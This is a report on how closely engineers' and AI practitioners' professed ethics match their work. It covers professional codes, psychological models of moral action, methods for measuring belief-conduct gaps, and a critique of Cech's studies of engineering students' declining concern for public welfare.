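# Stated ethical values and actual practice among computing and AI practitioners

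## What does it mean to say practice falls short of professed values?

Engineers, programmers and AI developers often say they care about public safety, fairness or privacy, and many of their employers publish similar principles. Researchers in sociology, psychology and software engineering have studied how closely daily work matches these statements. They have followed engineering students through their training, questioned working engineers and startup staff, asked programmers to decide hypothetical cases, and compared AI companies' published principles with the products they released. In this report, "practitioner" means anyone who designs, builds, tests, manages or governs software or AI systems for a living.

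Researchers who say that practice falls short are comparing it with a standard, which may be the profession's code of ethics, the practitioner's own stated beliefs, or the employer's principles. Their results can look contradictory until readers check which standard each study used.

### What professional codes require

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), last revised in July 2019, is a standard reference for engineers in the United States. Its first canon obliges engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", a duty generally called public welfare responsibility. When an employer or client overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify that employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The code of the IEEE, the international society of electrical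 and electronics engineers, has nearly the same "hold paramount" clause, as Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) noted.

The NSPE code also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of each employer and client, and forbids them to disclose confidential information without consent unless the law or the code authorises it. An engineer who keeps quiet about a defect can therefore cite the code in defence. The word "paramount" ranks the public first when these duties conflict, but the engineer still has to decide whether they do.

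The Association for Computing Machinery, a membership society for computing professionals, replaced its 1992 code in June 2018. ACM (2018) makes the public good "the paramount consideration" and addresses programmers' ordinary work more directly. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people" and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Anyone who sees signs of a risk that might lead to harm has a duty to report it, and may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. ACM also warns that capricious or misguided reporting can itself do harm.

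Both codes apply to individuals. NSPE explains in a closing note that real people perform engineering services and set firms' policies, so the obligations fall on them. ACM does expect leaders to adopt workplace policies consistent with its code, but a programmer who never joined ACM can't lose membership for ignoring it. A company's own AI principles are different because the company writes them and decides what, if anything, happens after a breach.

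### Three gaps

Ines, an invented example, is a developer at a company that sells recruitment software. She cares about fairness and says so when people ask. The company's website lists AI principles, including a promise to treat job applicants fairly. Ines trains a model on clients' past hiring decisions to rank new applicants. Nobody, including Ines, checks whether it ranks women, older people or members of ethnic minorities below equally qualified others, and the company ships it.

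Ines has a belief-conduct gap, the distance between what a person says they value and what they do at work. The company has a principle-product gap, the distance between the principles an organisation publishes and how it builds and releases its products. There is no code-belief gap on fairness, because Ines endorses what ACM's code requires. A code-belief gap is the distance between what a profession's code requires and what its members say they value, so strictly one measures it over a whole profession, and a single developer can only illustrate it. Small changes to the story show that the three gaps can occur separately.

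| What happens | Code-belief gap | Belief-conduct gap | Principle-product gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines values fairness but skips the test, and the company ships the model untested | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ines thinks fairness is no business of engineers, but the company makes her run the test and fix what she finds | Yes | No | No |
| Ines values fairness but skips the test, and an audit team runs it before release | No | Yes | No |
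| Ines runs the test, finds that the model favours men and objects, and her manager ships it anyway | No | No | Yes |

Now suppose Ines thinks fairness is none of her concern and skips the test. She acts as she believes, so she has no belief-conduct gap, but she has still breached the code. A narrow belief-conduct gap is therefore not by itself a sign of good conduct. In an interview for NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech reported that training wears down students' concern for public welfare. If it does, the code-belief gap widens, while the belief-conduct gap may shrink because graduates profess less.

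None of the gaps depends on harm having occurred. Even if the untested model turned out to rank everyone fairly, Ines would still have fallen short, because she had a duty to check.

### From value to act

Even if Ines is sincere, several things have to happen before her concern for fairness turns into a test. The American psychologist James Rest described them in a model of moral behaviour, which *Moral Motivation and the Four Component Model* (Thoma and Bebeau, 2013) dates to the early 1980s. A person has to notice that the situation raises a moral issue (sensitivity), judge which action is right (judgment), give that action priority over other things they want (motivation), and carry it through (implementation). These are easiest to follow as steps, although Rest thought of them as processes that influence one another.

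People can fail to notice a problem without any ill will. In her NSPE interview, Cech said a computer science student had told her that his lab was building facial-recognition software to help autistic children learn to read emotions. When some high-school students toured the lab, several could not get the tool to work, and one correctly remarked that it did not work on black people. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to try it on darker skin. Ines might simply be assigned to "improve ranking accuracy" and do so without noticing a problem.

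If she does notice, she may judge badly. She sees that the past hires were mostly men, deletes the gender column from the data and thinks that has solved the problem, although the model can still infer gender from hobbies or the name of a college. Or she may judge correctly that she ought to test, but give more weight to the release date or her standing with the team. Even if she puts fairness first, she may fail at the last step because she has no data on applicants' ethnicity, her manager refuses her the two weeks she needs, or she keeps putting the test off until the launch.

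Rest insisted that competence at one of these does not guarantee competence at another. In *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development* (2026), Pappas and Berne use his model to argue that engineering ethics courses have done much more for awareness and reasoning than for motivation and action. They cite reviews in which measures of moral judgment explained roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in observed moral behaviour. The figure is not specific to engineers, but it counts against the idea that better reasoning alone would close the gap.

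### How well intentions predict behaviour

In a review of psychological research, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) combined six meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 465 studies. They found an average correlation of .42 between what people intended and what they later did. A correlation of 0 would mean that intentions did not help predict behaviour, and 1 would mean a perfect match. About 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (.42 squared) was associated with intentions.

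Suppose that 100 of 200 people intend to do something, and that 100 of the 200 end up doing it. A correlation of .42 between intention and action then means that 71 of those who intended to act do so, as do 29 of those who did not. Intentions matter a good deal, but 29 people who intended to act still do not. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, call such people "inclined abstainers". The two kinds of mismatch are equally common in this example, but Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the real mismatch to inclined abstainers and much less of it to people who act without having intended to.

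A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Webb and Sheeran, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), therefore collected 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36, which suggests that strengthening intentions does change behaviour, but by a smaller amount.

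A professed value probably predicts behaviour less well than an intention does. Conner and Norman put the correlation between attitudes and behaviour at only .30, where an attitude means how good or bad a person thinks it would be to do a particular thing. "Fairness matters to me" is vaguer than that, and Sheeran and Webb report that people do better with specific goals than with general ones such as "do your best". They also report that when an intention serves an identity a person wants, and others notice the intention, the person becomes less likely to act on it, apparently because they already feel they have that identity.

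Much of this research concerns exercise, diet and similar health behaviour. A person who intends to go running does not need a manager's approval or a colleague's data, as a software developer acting on an ethical value might. The figures are good evidence that some gap between intention and action is normal for people in general, but they do not measure its size among software developers.

### Why the same conduct can have different causes

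Someone may know that Ines professed fairness and shipped an untested model without knowing why. Some of the possible reasons are much more blameworthy than others, and they call for different remedies.

She may be a hypocrite, someone who professes fairness for the credit it brings but does not hold the value, or holds it much more weakly than she claims. A researcher who then records a gap between her beliefs and her conduct has really found one between her words and her beliefs. Or she may show weakness of will, meaning that she holds the value, thinks she ought to run the test and could run it this week, but does not. Sheeran and Webb list the ordinary ways this happens, including procrastination, competing goals, justifications that people invent for their own lapses, and forgetting. They describe an experiment by Einstein and colleagues in which 8 per cent of healthy young participants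 forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent did when their attention was divided.

Ignorance can cause a failure at either of Rest's first two steps. Ines might not know that a model can reproduce the discrimination in its training data, or she might know this but not how to test for it. Her ignorance excuses her only partly, because ACM expects professionals to maintain their competence and to tell the employer or client when they lack the expertise for a job.

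Ines lacks power when she knows, cares and tries, but someone else decides. Lack of power also covers people who say nothing because they expect to lose by speaking. Pappas and Berne argue that people in organisations more often stay silent because they have weighed what they would lose by speaking than because they are cowardly. The boundary between lack of power and weakness of will is blurry because Ines could nearly always do something, even if only resign. Calling her powerless is therefore partly a judgment about how much she should sacrifice for the value.

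Finally, she may sincerely disagree about what fairness requires. One developer may think a fair model should recommend men and women at equal rates, another that it should make mistakes about them equally often, and a third that it should take no account of sex at all. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. The codes do not settle such questions. ACM describes its own as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and leaves professionals to weigh principles whose relevance varies with the issue. Those principles can also conflict here, because testing for ethnic bias usually takes data on ethnicity, while under the privacy principle professionals should collect only the minimum of personal information. A developer who declines to collect that data might be acting on her values, but an outside observer with a different idea of fairness would still count her as falling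 short.

### Disengagement and decoupling

Three terms from psychology and sociology describe how a gap can persist among people who think of themselves as decent. The psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, uses "moral disengagement" for the reasoning by which people excuse conduct that breaks their own standards and so avoid condemning themselves. They may recast the act as worthy, give it a harmless name, shift responsibility to others, play down the consequences, or blame or belittle the people they harm. Ines might tell herself that the client makes the final hiring decision, or that human recruiters are worse. Most of Bandura's examples come from war and atrocity, but his account also covers legitimate enterprises in which considerate people each do a small, separate part of something harmful.

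Cech's similar-sounding phrase, "culture of disengagement", has a different meaning. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* uses it for a set of beliefs, meanings and practices that treat ethical and public welfare concerns as "tangential to 'real' engineering". An engineer who has absorbed this culture doesn't need excuses for neglecting public welfare, because it never seemed part of the job.

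Decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a formal policy that leaves its daily work unchanged. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt structures that society regards as proper in order to gain legitimacy and resources. Those structures often get in the way of efficient work, so organisations keep them separate from the work and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. Ines's employer could publish its fairness principle in this way, without anyone lying, and have no bias test in its release process. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, later reconsidered the idea in light of growing pressure on organisations to align policy with practice. They drew attention to a second form, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for its supposed purpose. An example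 would be a company that runs its required bias test when the test is too crude to catch anything.

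## How do researchers measure the gap?

To measure a belief-conduct gap, researchers have to find out what a person values and, separately, what that person did when the value was at stake. Few studies of practitioners do both. Many record only the value, and others ask about value and conduct in one questionnaire, so the conduct is self-reported. The other two gaps are easier to study. Researchers can compare survey answers with the text of a code of ethics or, without questioning anyone, compare a company's published principles with its products.

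Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared professors' stated values with their behaviour. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about eight moral issues, including voting, charitable giving and answering students' e-mails. For some issues, they also had direct evidence of behaviour. To test e-mail habits, they sent the professors three messages that looked like queries from students. Most of the professors had said that neglecting such messages was morally bad and that they answered at least 95 per cent of them. Their moral opinions had no significant correlation with their actual replies, and their estimates of their own reliability had at best a weak one. Three messages are a small sample of anyone's habits, which would weaken any correlation. Still, a survey alone would have made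 the professors' behaviour look better than it was.

### Values and reasoning

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how important they consider different things. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, listed seven considerations in engineering work, such as cost, health and safety, and ethics, and had students rate the importance of each. Ratings show what people are willing to endorse, but a student can call all seven extremely important, while an engineer on a fixed budget has to favour some over others.

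Asking people to rank values or risks forces them to choose which matter most. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues asked 25 AI developers in Europe to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency and explain the order. The explanations are useful because a reader can't tell from a number alone what the person had in mind. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier survey in which AI practitioners and members of the US public prioritised 12 values for responsible AI, the industry's usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

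Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined results from 128 study conditions with 4,598 participants. They found that attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were stable and came easily to mind, and that direct experience made them come to mind more easily. A developer's answer that fairness is "very important" should therefore predict their conduct better if they have already tested several models for bias than if they first considered the matter when answering the questionnaire.

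Moral disengagement scales measure how readily people accept excuses for misconduct. Howland and colleagues used a scale with 24 statements, three for each of eight kinds of excuse, and students marked how far they agreed with each. A typical statement is "Sharing test questions is just a way of helping your friends." A high score doesn't show that a student has ever used such an excuse. The statements also concern theft, fights, teasing and schoolwork, and none mentions engineering, so a developer who would never excuse shoplifting might still find it easy to think of bias as the client's problem. Howland and colleagues suggest that their students' steady scores may conflict with Cech's findings, but the scale doesn't measure Cech's culture of disengagement, so the scores are weak evidence about it.

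Tests of moral reasoning measure the judgment step in Rest's model. The best known is the Defining Issues Test (now DIT-2), in which people read short dilemmas, then rate and rank considerations by how much each should count in the decision. Their score rises with the weight they give to general moral principles over self-interest or convention. But people can recognise a good argument without acting on it. Howland and colleagues describe a survey of engineering students, 450 of whom answered twice, two years apart. Over that time, these students' DIT-2 scores rose and they volunteered more, but they also became more likely to cheat. The DIT-2 may also be too general to detect what engineers learn. After one graduate engineering course, students improved on a test built around engineering cases but not on the DIT-2.

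### Hypothetical cases and accounts of the past

A vignette study gives people a short invented case and asks what they would do. In one that Howland and colleagues used, a software engineer is updating a client's payroll system and notices that someone has altered it to keep two sets of records, probably to hide unpaid wages. Students could covertly reverse the change, report it to a supervisor, ask for another project or ignore it, and the researchers scored reporting as correct. An answer shows whether a student knows the approved response, but the student doesn't have to discover the problem or report it to a real supervisor.

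The scoring also depends on the researchers' own view of what is right. In another case, a consulting engineer finds that seepage from a planned factory could contaminate groundwater far more than earlier estimated. Her client tells her not to mention it to the county commission. The "correct" answer is to end the contract, and a student who would tell the commission gets no credit. Yet the NSPE code arguably supports telling the commission, because it includes a duty to notify an appropriate authority.

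A hiring study described by Jerolmack and Khan (2014) in *Talk Is Cheap* shows most clearly how far vignette answers can differ from conduct. The sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' answers about a hypothetical black ex-offender with their treatment of real applicants who fitted the description. The answers implied that 61.7 per cent would call such a man back, but only 14.7 per cent did. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because an employer willing to hire the man in the vignette might have preferred another candidate that week, but this seems unlikely to explain a 47-point difference. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which people's answers matched their behaviour more closely when the hypothetical problem gave them more context.

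People sometimes behave better than they say they would. In the 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Only one turned them away, but when he later asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes.

Self-reports of past actions can be inaccurate, even though they seem safer than predictions because the act has already happened. People may answer a different question from the one they heard. When factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings, the researcher who had watched them concluded that they were saying how often they pictured themselves going, or how often they ought to go.

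Researchers can check software developers' self-reports unusually well because a program can log what developers do. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues monitored 2,443 software engineers in the application where they write code. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of the study (2021), the engineers thought they spent half their time on testing, but the logs showed a quarter. In *How (Much) Do Developers Test?*, 40 software engineering students overestimated their testing time threefold. These studies concern ordinary checks that code works, not tests for bias, and logs from one application miss work done elsewhere. They also compare people's conduct with their beliefs about it, not with their values. Even so, if engineers are this wrong about a routine technical task, researchers have little reason to trust unaided estimates of ethical work.

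Self-reports can be wrong in two ways. If every developer reports twice as much testing as they actually do, the survey's average is wrong but its ranking of who tests more is still right. If only some developers do this and the rest report accurately, the ranking is unreliable too. The professors' estimates of their e-mail habits seem to have the second problem.

Interviews let researchers ask practitioners why they acted as they did. Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, list five ways the answers can mislead. Interviewees may lie about their motives or misremember them. They may make a decision sound more reasonable than it was, supply a motive for something they did without thinking, or give one motive when they had several. A developer who says "we had no time" about a missing bias test could be doing any of these or could be telling the truth.

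### Observation, documents and experiments

A researcher who sits with a team can see what its members do, including who raises concerns and who overrules them. In contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people do their ordinary work and asks them about it as they go. Ethnographers stay much longer, sometimes for years. Jerolmack and Khan cite Annette Lareau's study of American families, in which working-class and middle-class mothers described similar ideals of intensive mothering in interviews, but Lareau observed two quite different ways of bringing up children. Two software teams that both say "we take fairness seriously" might differ as much. The drawbacks are that one team may be unlike the next, companies can refuse access, and people may behave better while someone is watching.

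Researchers can also inspect code, model documentation and release records. These show what a team produced without relying on anyone's memory, so they are especially useful for measuring the principle-product gap. They are weaker evidence about individuals. A bias test might be in the code because one developer insisted on it or because a client demanded it, and a developer may have run a test by hand and left no record. A completed fairness form is also poor evidence that anyone looked hard for unfairness, because it may have been filled in as a formality. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners in several of the studies it reviews feared that their employers' responsible AI processes were turning into box-ticking.

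Experiments can show what changes people's decisions. For example, researchers have shown the ACM code to a random subset of participants and compared the two groups' answers to hypothetical cases. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the experiment still records answers rather than conduct. Field experiments, such as Pager and Quillian's or the test with students' e-mails, record real conduct. However, they usually require deception and work only for acts that an outsider can prompt. Researchers can easily e-mail a professor, but few could put a biased dataset into a company's product to see who objects.

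### What researchers have used to study responsible AI

Deng and colleagues gathered 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI in industry, published up to August 2025, and counted the methods they used. Interviews were used in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys in 28, with an average of 201. Workshops were used in 26, typically with about a dozen people. Only three studies used contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments, together at most about 3 per cent of the total. Some studies combined methods, so the counts overlap.

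Most of what researchers know about AI practitioners' conduct comes from practitioners' own descriptions of it. Deng and colleagues, for example, report that awareness of responsible AI has grown while daily practice lags behind, but the evidence for both claims is largely what practitioners say.

They left out studies without human participants, so their count doesn't measure how often researchers inspect products and documents. They want more long-term and ethnographic work but acknowledge that access to practitioners is a serious obstacle.

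### The missing denominator

Survey answers can be accurate and still produce a misleading gap. Suppose 80 of 100 developers call fairness important and 30 have tested a system for bias in the past year. The gap appears to be 50 percentage points, but some of the developers who didn't test may have had no system to test, and the researchers can't tell how many unless they also ask.

| Invented group | Developers | Tested for bias |
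|---|---|---|
| Call fairness important and had a system to test | 40 | 25 |
| Call fairness important but had no system to test | 40 | 0 |
| Do not call fairness important | 20 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 30 |

Half of the developers who value fairness had no system to test, perhaps because they maintain payment software or design screens. Of the 40 who had one, 25 tested it and 15 (37.5 per cent) did not. The headline figure of 50 adds these 15 to the 40 who had no system, then subtracts the five who tested without calling fairness important, perhaps because a manager told them to.

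The two measurements have to come from the same people, because a reader can't work out from the two totals alone how many developers valued fairness but did not test for it. If all 30 testers valued fairness, the answer is 50. If 20 of them did not, it is 70. In the table, it is 55.

The headline leaves out the number of people who had a chance to act. To use that number as the denominator, researchers have to decide what counts as a chance. Ines, the developer of the recruitment model, had a system to test, but if she had no data on applicants' ethnicity and no permission to collect any, researchers might disagree about whether to count her. Under a stricter definition, the denominator is smaller and a larger share of the remaining failures are ones the developers could have avoided. The numerator can also be wrong. If five of the 25 people who reported testing had exaggerated, the true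 shortfall would be 20 in 40, not 15.

### Candour and volunteers

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give researchers answers that make one look good, can distort the measured gap in either direction. The gap looks too wide if developers exaggerate how much they value fairness but report their testing honestly, and too narrow if they exaggerate their testing instead. Klymenko and colleagues sent participants the full interview guide in advance to help them feel prepared, and they concede that this may have amplified the bias. A developer who expects a question about privacy safeguards can read up on them before the interview.

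Researchers can reduce the bias by promising anonymity, letting people answer alone, or asking about their last project instead of their general habits. They can also ask what colleagues do. That may draw franker answers, but people may not know, or may judge their colleagues unfairly.

A technique called randomised response gives people stronger protection. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose the question is "Have you ever released a model without a required test?" and 65 of 100 people say yes. About 50 of those answers come from the coin. The other 15 come from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate is 30 per cent, and nobody can tell which individuals have done it. The estimate is less precise than one from direct questions, because about half the answers are determined by the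 coin. The method also helps only when people know the truth and would rather hide it, so it would not correct the answer of an engineer who sincerely but wrongly believes that she spends half her time on testing.

Since the bias pushes people towards flattering answers, unflattering ones deserve more trust. A developer gains little by admitting that she skipped a test. An admission that blames someone else, such as a manager who allowed no time, is an exception because it can serve as an excuse.

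Relying on volunteers creates another problem, since people who agree to discuss ethics may care about it more than those who decline. Klymenko and colleagues approached more than 150 developers on LinkedIn and interviewed 17 of them, along with eight personal contacts or referrals. Of the 757 students who answered Howland and colleagues' first survey, 226 completed all three. The researchers found no significant difference in initial scores between those who stayed and those who dropped out, but they could not make this comparison for students who never signed up. Studies of AI practitioners also draw on a narrow pool. Deng and colleagues found only nine studies with participants from Asia, and many of the studies that reported gender and race noted that white, Western men were overrepresented.

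If volunteers are unusually conscientious, a study will overstate how many practitioners hold a value and probably how many act on it. The effect on the gap between the two is hard to predict.

### Can talk be evidence of conduct?

In 2014, Jerolmack and Khan started a debate among sociologists by accusing many of their colleagues of an "attitudinal fallacy", "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts". They think the problem goes beyond lying or bad memory, because what people say and what they do both depend heavily on the situation, and an interview is a situation of its own. They borrow the example of a woman who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she can't afford while shopping with a friend she competes with. They think it makes no sense to ask whether her statement or her purchase shows her "real" attitude. Even a survey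 with a perfectly representative sample of people covers only one situation, that of answering the survey.

They would keep interviews, but they think researchers who rely on them should either present their findings as evidence of what people say or show that such statements predict behaviour, as they do for voting.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, replied that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question by which to judge a method. They argued that interviews reveal how people classify the world, what they aspire to and where they draw moral boundaries. Interviews also make it easier to compare matched groups, whereas an ethnographer depends on whichever group grants access. And an observer can't tell why people did something just from seeing them do it. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*,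 suggested ways to moderate the critique, while another reply was titled *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014). Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, recounts a further reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. This matters in a workplace, where a developer who tells a meeting that a model is not ready for release has taken an action and may face consequences. Telling an interviewer the same thing a year later is a different act with much less at stake.

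Jerolmack and Khan have the better case on the narrow question of the gap between belief and conduct. An interview alone cannot establish how often developers test for bias, and a study that relies on the same interview for evidence of both the value and the act has not measured the act independently. But their title, *Talk Is Cheap*, is too sweeping, because Conner and Norman report a moderate correlation between intentions and behaviour in their review.

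Observation also misses some of the evidence this subject most needs. Small and Cook point out that an observer can see that someone did not act but not whether the person decided against it. They add that people often hide their attitudes from those with power over them, as employees do from bosses. Someone watching Ines at her desk would see her ship the model without a bias test, but would have to ask her to find out whether she had weighed the test against the deadline, feared her manager's reaction or never thought of it.

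## Do engineering students lose concern for public welfare as they train?

Engineering students usually start their degrees with a high concern for public welfare. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, found that students at four American colleges lost some of that concern over the next four years, and writers on engineering ethics often cite her work as evidence that the training itself reduces it. Researchers at other universities have since found that students' scores on measures of this concern mostly stay steady, with small falls on some measures.

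All of these studies asked students about their values without observing their conduct, so the results concern only the code-belief gap.

### What Cech asked and what changed

The 245 students in the 2010 paper began engineering degrees in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College (a women's college) and Olin College (which teaches only engineering). They answered a web survey each year for four years, and Cech analysed only those who stayed in engineering.

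She asked them how much three things matter to a successful career and how important four aims were to them personally. She averaged their ratings of the four aims into a score she called "social consciousness".

| Question | Item | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful career | Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Successful career | Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
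| Successful career | Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Personal importance | Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Personal importance | Being active in my community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| Personal importance | Helping promote racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Personal importance | Helping others who are in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |
| Personal importance | Social consciousness score | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

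The later answers to the career questions come from students' third year, and the later answers to the personal questions come from their fourth. Career answers range from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). The top of the personal scale is 4 in Cech's text but 5 in her table, which matters when comparing her scores with those from other studies.

Every average fell, though by very different amounts. The item closest to the codes, professional and ethical responsibilities, fell by only 0.12 and stayed above 4. Understanding how people use machines fell by far the most, but that drop is also the hardest to interpret because the question was about what makes a career successful. A student who specialises in semiconductor materials may conclude that her future job has little to do with how people use machines, and lower her rating without caring any less about users. Or she may have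 noticed during an internship that employers don't reward such knowledge. The personal questions are better evidence of what students value, and most of the drops on those questions were smaller.

In her 2014 article, which made the phrase "culture of disengagement" familiar, Cech analysed 326 students from the same four colleges. MIT students made up 55 per cent of the sample, up from 36 per cent in the earlier paper. She told NSPE in an interview that concern had declined significantly on all four measures (the three career items and the social consciousness score).

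Cech also surveyed a smaller group 18 months after graduation, once they had taken engineering jobs, and found that their interest in public welfare had not returned. This counts against the idea that students stop thinking about the public during exams and start again when they meet real users. Eighteen months is early in a career, though, and Cech told NSPE that she would like to know how these views change as people stay longer in the workforce.

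### Three beliefs that could produce a decline

Cech doesn't think engineers are cold-hearted. She attributes the decline to three beliefs that she thinks students absorb in the course of becoming engineers.

Depoliticization is the belief that engineers can and should keep cultural and political questions out of technical work. In a structural engineering exercise, students might calculate the thickness of a beam from the load on a bridge without considering which neighbourhood will lose houses to the approach road. After a few hundred such exercises, a student may come to regard that question as someone else's subject. She told NSPE that colleges often push these issues into a separate ethics class. Such a class might meet once a week for a semester.

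People who hold to technical/social dualism treat technical and social skills as separate and value the technical ones far more. A student who thinks this way can accept that the neighbourhood matters and still feel that worrying about it is softer work than engineering.

Meritocratic ideology is the belief that talent and effort bring success in a fair system, so people who fail have only themselves to blame. Cech thinks this belief makes talk of public welfare seem illegitimate, because if the poor are at fault for their poverty, engineers have no obvious reason to do anything about it. She acknowledges that the belief is common well outside engineering.

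She has some personal experience of this culture, with degrees in both electrical engineering and sociology. When she raised questions from her sociology courses about access and equality in engineering classes, her professor and classmates found them odd.

The account is plausible, but the survey supports it only indirectly. Students rated their own values and their programmes' priorities. None of the items Cech lists measured whether they believed that technical work should be free of politics or that people generally get what they deserve. She therefore can't show that the students who came to hold these three beliefs were the ones whose concern declined.

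### Did the programmes cause it?

Cech measured how much emphasis students thought their programme placed on ethical and social issues, on policy, and on a broad education in the humanities and social sciences. On a four-point scale, these averaged 2.94 in the first year and 2.82 in the third. Emphasis on foundations in maths and science averaged 3.73 and 3.76 in the same years. Cech asked students instead of staff because staff may believe they teach social responsibility while their students hear nothing about it.

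She then used regression to estimate how students' social consciousness varied with the emphasis they saw on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year, holding sex and college constant. Students who saw more emphasis had higher social consciousness in their fourth year, and their scores had fallen less. From this she concluded that the lack of emphasis was "causally related" to the decline.

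The regressions can't show that emphasizing public welfare in teaching helps students stay concerned about it. A student who cares about public welfare may remember a brief class discussion of a collapsed bridge that a classmate forgets. She would then report more emphasis and might also keep her concern longer, even if the emphasis had no effect on her. Because both measures come from the same student's answers, the survey can't separate this from the effect of teaching.

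The link between programme emphasis and change in students' views is also weak. Programme emphasis, sex and college together accounted for 17.5 per cent of the variation in students' fourth-year social consciousness, but only 5.6 per cent of the variation in how much it had changed. They accounted for none of the change in students' ratings of understanding how people use machines, the item that fell furthest. Students also reported slightly more emphasis on ethical and social issues in the third year than in the first (2.95 against 2.81), while their own ratings of professional and ethical responsibilities fell.

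A further problem is Cech's finding that students who saw their programme's emphasis shrink had higher social consciousness at the end, the reverse of what one would expect if low emphasis lowers concern. She suggests that these students noticed the neglect and resisted it. Some probably did, but if low emphasis can either weaken or strengthen a student's concern, the theory fits almost any result. A simpler explanation is that students who care more about public welfare rate their programmes more harshly, which would make their reports a poor guide to what the programmes taught.

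Comparing the colleges avoids some of this difficulty, since students at one college share much of the same teaching. Smith's students reported significantly more emphasis on social and ethical matters than MIT's, yet their concern declined too, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*. In the 2014 article's regressions, however, Smith's students rated professional and ethical responsibilities nearly half a point higher than MIT's after adjustment for their first-year answers, though Cech found no significant difference on the other three measures. Only about 47 of the 326 students were from Smith, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

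Cech thinks the colleges are similar because even innovative programmes have to look legitimate to accreditors and the rest of the profession, which pulls them back towards the traditional pattern. She may be right, but the similarity makes it hard for her to show that a different kind of programme would produce different graduates.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with students outside engineering. If history and biology students also became less idealistic between 18 and 22, engineering culture would not be needed to explain the decline. Cech granted this possibility when IEEE Spectrum raised it, and replied that a programme that fails to counteract young adults' growing cynicism is "similarly problematic". This is a reasonable criticism of engineering education, because the profession says it trains people to put the public first. But failing to prevent a decline is different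 from causing one, so the reply gives up the claim that engineering culture is the cause.

Other research offers only part of the missing comparison. Howland and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Sax and colleagues, which found that engineering students were on average less committed to social action than students in other disciplines. This difference could exist because engineering attracts students who are already less committed, and it doesn't show that their commitment declines faster than other students' does.

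Researchers could learn more by changing how students are taught and measuring whether their beliefs change. Cech recommends teaching ethics in circuits and thermodynamics courses so that students see it as part of the subject. Frye and Streiner (2026), in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, asked 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China to rate her three career items. Students who had encountered ethics in other courses rated all three items higher than those who had not. Students who had taken an ethics course for technical professions gave a higher rating only to understanding how people use machines, and those who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course rated none of the items differently.

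Frye and Streiner conclude that integrated ethics teaching is the most effective kind. This fits Cech's advice, but they surveyed each student only once and relied on students' own reports of the ethics teaching they had received. Students who already care about ethics are more likely to remember that a design course included it. Frye and Streiner call for surveys before and after such teaching.

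### What later studies found

Bielefeldt and Canney (2016), in *Changes in the Social Responsibility Attitudes of Engineering Students Over Time*, found that most students' attitudes did not change, while scores fell for 23 per cent and rose for 20 per cent. An average can stay nearly flat while many individual scores change, and scores in some groups may still fall. Wilson and Bowen (2026), in *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism*, cite the same study as evidence of decline, pointing to a military academy, a private engineering college and a technical public college. The citation omits that scores rose for almost as many students as they fell.

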